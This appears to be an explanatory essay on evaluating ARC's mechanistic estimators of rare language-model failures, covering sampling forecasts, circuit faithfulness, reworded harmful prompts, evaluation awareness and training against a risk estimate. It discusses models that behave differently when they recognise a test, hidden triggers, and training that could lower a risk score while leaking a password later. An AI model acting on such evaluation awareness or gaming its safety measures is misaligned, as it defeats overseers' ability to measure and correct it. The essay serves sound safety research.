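Angell and colleagues reported accurate forecasts for unseen prompts, but their test was easier. They randomly divided 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful questions and used 30% of them to predict the worst of the other 70%. The second group was only a little over twice as large as the first, and most of the original questions probably had rewordings in both.

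Nobody appears to have compared a forecast of this kind with an estimate from a large model's weights. Both should be of the same quantity, such as the share of prompts with an elicitation probability above 50%. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of such quantities were off by a factor of 6 or 7 on average, so a smaller disagreement would be weak evidence against the estimate.

If the weight-based estimate were 1,000 times higher than the forecast, the estimator might have found a trigger that the sample lacked. Researchers could then use the advice to look for prompts that set it off. If the estimate were 1,000 times lower, they would have reason to suspect that the estimator had missed a connection, because the forecast at least starts from measured probabilities. But Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

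Agreement between the estimate and the sampling result would be reassuring about failures that become gradually more likely from one prompt to the next, but much less so about a well-hidden trigger. The sample wouldn't contain the trigger, and an estimator that presumes independence wouldn't include it without a reason, so both numbers would be low.

### Circuits as advice

A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers believe is responsible for a particular behaviour. They usually test a claimed circuit by disabling everything else and measuring how much of the behaviour remains:

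faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m measures how much higher the network scores the right answer than a wrong one. G is the full network, C is the network with only the circuit working normally, and ∅ is the network with everything disabled. If m is 5 for G, 4.6 for C and 1 for ∅, the faithfulness is 0.9.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task also explains another version. They used three language models with up to 8 billion parameters and tasks such as addition and remembering which object is in which box. Each version's circuit worked on the other in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits transferred, and in 7 neither did. One circuit had a faithfulness of 0.93 when the question was about the first object in a list, but only 0.27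 when it was about the eighth.

A circuit can also score high on faithfulness when it combines several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on a mixture of addition and box problems, and the one they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, which is worse than disabling everything.

Another common test is to remove the circuit and run the rest of the network. If the circuit is necessary, the behaviour should disappear. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports near-random scores for the rest of the network whichever method had found the circuit, even though some circuits reproduced the model's behaviour much better than others. So this test did little to separate good circuits from bad ones.

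Within ARC's framework, Hilton instead proposes judging an explanation by how well it lets an algorithm estimate the network's behaviour. Testers could run the same estimator with no circuit as advice, with the claimed circuit, and with a random circuit of the same size. If the claimed circuit reduced the mean squared error no more than the random one, it would have added nothing useful. Testers should include several versions of the task, since a circuit for the first object might worsen the estimate for the eighth.

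A list of connections may not be enough, though. It shows which parts matter but not what they compute, and an estimator needs information about how the parts' activations are related. ARC found recognizable parts in its 432-parameter network but still couldn't use them to estimate the network's accuracy adequately.

The estimator could also predict what happens when someone removes a component. Suppose it predicts that disabling one connection will cut accuracy from 80% to 30%. Running the altered model on 2,500 prompts would measure the actual accuracy to within about one point, and testers could repeat this for hundreds of connections. Accurate predictions would be strong evidence that the estimator had captured how the parts work together on ordinary prompts. But the test would miss a mechanism that acts only on a rare trigger, because removing it would have no visible effect on those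 prompts.

Both proposals need a working estimator for a trained language model. Hilton acknowledged in 2025 that ARC hadn't shown that mechanistic estimates could match sampling for realistic transformers.

### Changed inputs

Christiano hopes that an explanation of why a model does well in training will also predict when the model will stop doing well. Testers could check this by changing the inputs and asking for new estimates. In the mathematics example, they might write the problems in words or add irrelevant information, then see whether the estimator predicts the drop in success before anyone measures it.

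A test closer to safety would use reworded harmful questions, for which measurements already exist. Angell and colleagues had another language model rewrite each question 25 times without trying to trick the model under test. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ chance of giving a harmful answer. With the worst rewording, the chance was 0.19, about 200,000 times higher. An estimator could predict the probability for the original question and each rewording. Ordinary sampling can check the high probabilities with little compute.

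Predicting such a jump from the weights would be good evidence for ARC's approach, because the fear is that something rare in testing will become common in use. Forecasts from samples are less accurate under changes like this. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the sample in the password experiment only from the mildest prompts and the deployment set from the others, the forecast's squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

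Testers can check only the changes they can think of and produce. The estimator might handle every rewording well and still be wrong about an input that nobody knows how to write.

### Models that recognize tests

Measured behaviour is an imperfect standard because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Christiano thinks current AI systems are already fully aware when people are evaluating them.

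Suppose a model leaks secrets on one real prompt in 1,000, but on only one prompt in a million when it detects a test. Testers would measure the lower rate. A correct estimate of one in 1,000 for real prompts would then seem 1,000 times too high, and the testers might wrongly reject the estimator.

Testers can make the comparison fair by giving the estimator exactly the inputs they use in the test. The weights and inputs determine how likely each answer is, whether or not the model recognizes the test. But a good score would then show only that the estimator accurately predicts how the model behaves in tests. Replaying real conversations would help to check predictions about ordinary use, though a replay can't easily reproduce live websites or other people's reactions.

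An estimator that worked from the weights might find the part of the network that recognizes when the model is being tested, and predict what the model would do if that part stayed inactive. Researchers could try to suppress the same part and compare the model's behavior with the prediction. This would be one of the more useful checks, but it assumes that they can suppress the recognition without disturbing anything else.

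### Training against the estimate

ARC wants to estimate a model's risk and also to train the model until that estimate is acceptably low. Gradient descent can do this if the estimate changes smoothly with the weights. According to *Discussing the application of heuristic estimators to adversarial training*, a comment under one of ARC's hiring posts, the estimate does change smoothly in the examples ARC has considered.

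A check made before a model is trained to lower its estimate may not hold afterwards. Suppose 1,000 versions of a model all have a true catastrophe rate of 10⁻⁹, and an estimator is right on average on a logarithmic scale but typically off by a factor of ten in either direction. A developer who picks the version with the lowest estimate will usually get one whose estimate is more than 1,000 times too low, though that version is no safer than the others. Gradient descent is a far more thorough search than choosing among 1,000 versions.

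Schwarzer and Niekum saw a similar effect when they trained a model to make sample-based forecasts of its worst failures more accurate. Without safeguards, the training made the model easier to forecast but also more dangerous. The squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. Their main method therefore blocks any part of the training signal that would raise a prompt's risk.

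The researchers also checked the result with a measurement that wasn't used in training. The risk score measured only the first token of a reply, so a model could have lowered its score by leaking the password later. In 8,064 longer replies, the original model leaked the password 388 times, 170 of them only after the first token, while the trained model never leaked it. This is a good example of how to check a model after training, though it covers only password leaks in a model with 4 billion parameters.

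The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that a mechanistic estimator should be harder to fool than a behavioural test, because it never extrapolates from observed behaviour. ARC also believes that an estimator can withstand an adversary only if someone monitors the model's training, so that the advice given to the estimator covers any new way the model could misbehave as it develops.

ARC hasn't demonstrated this, and its conjecture doesn't quite cover the case. The conjecture is that each training algorithm has a suitable explaining algorithm, but here the training algorithm uses the explaining algorithm's advice, so changing one changes the other. The conjecture implies that some explaining algorithm could assess the finished model accurately, but not that this would be the one the model was trained against.

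A developer could repeat the earlier checks after training, with new planted behaviours, new changes to the inputs and perhaps a second estimator that wasn't used in training. These checks would have to stay separate from training, because retraining after each failure gives dangerous models more chances to pass by luck. If each dangerous version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%.
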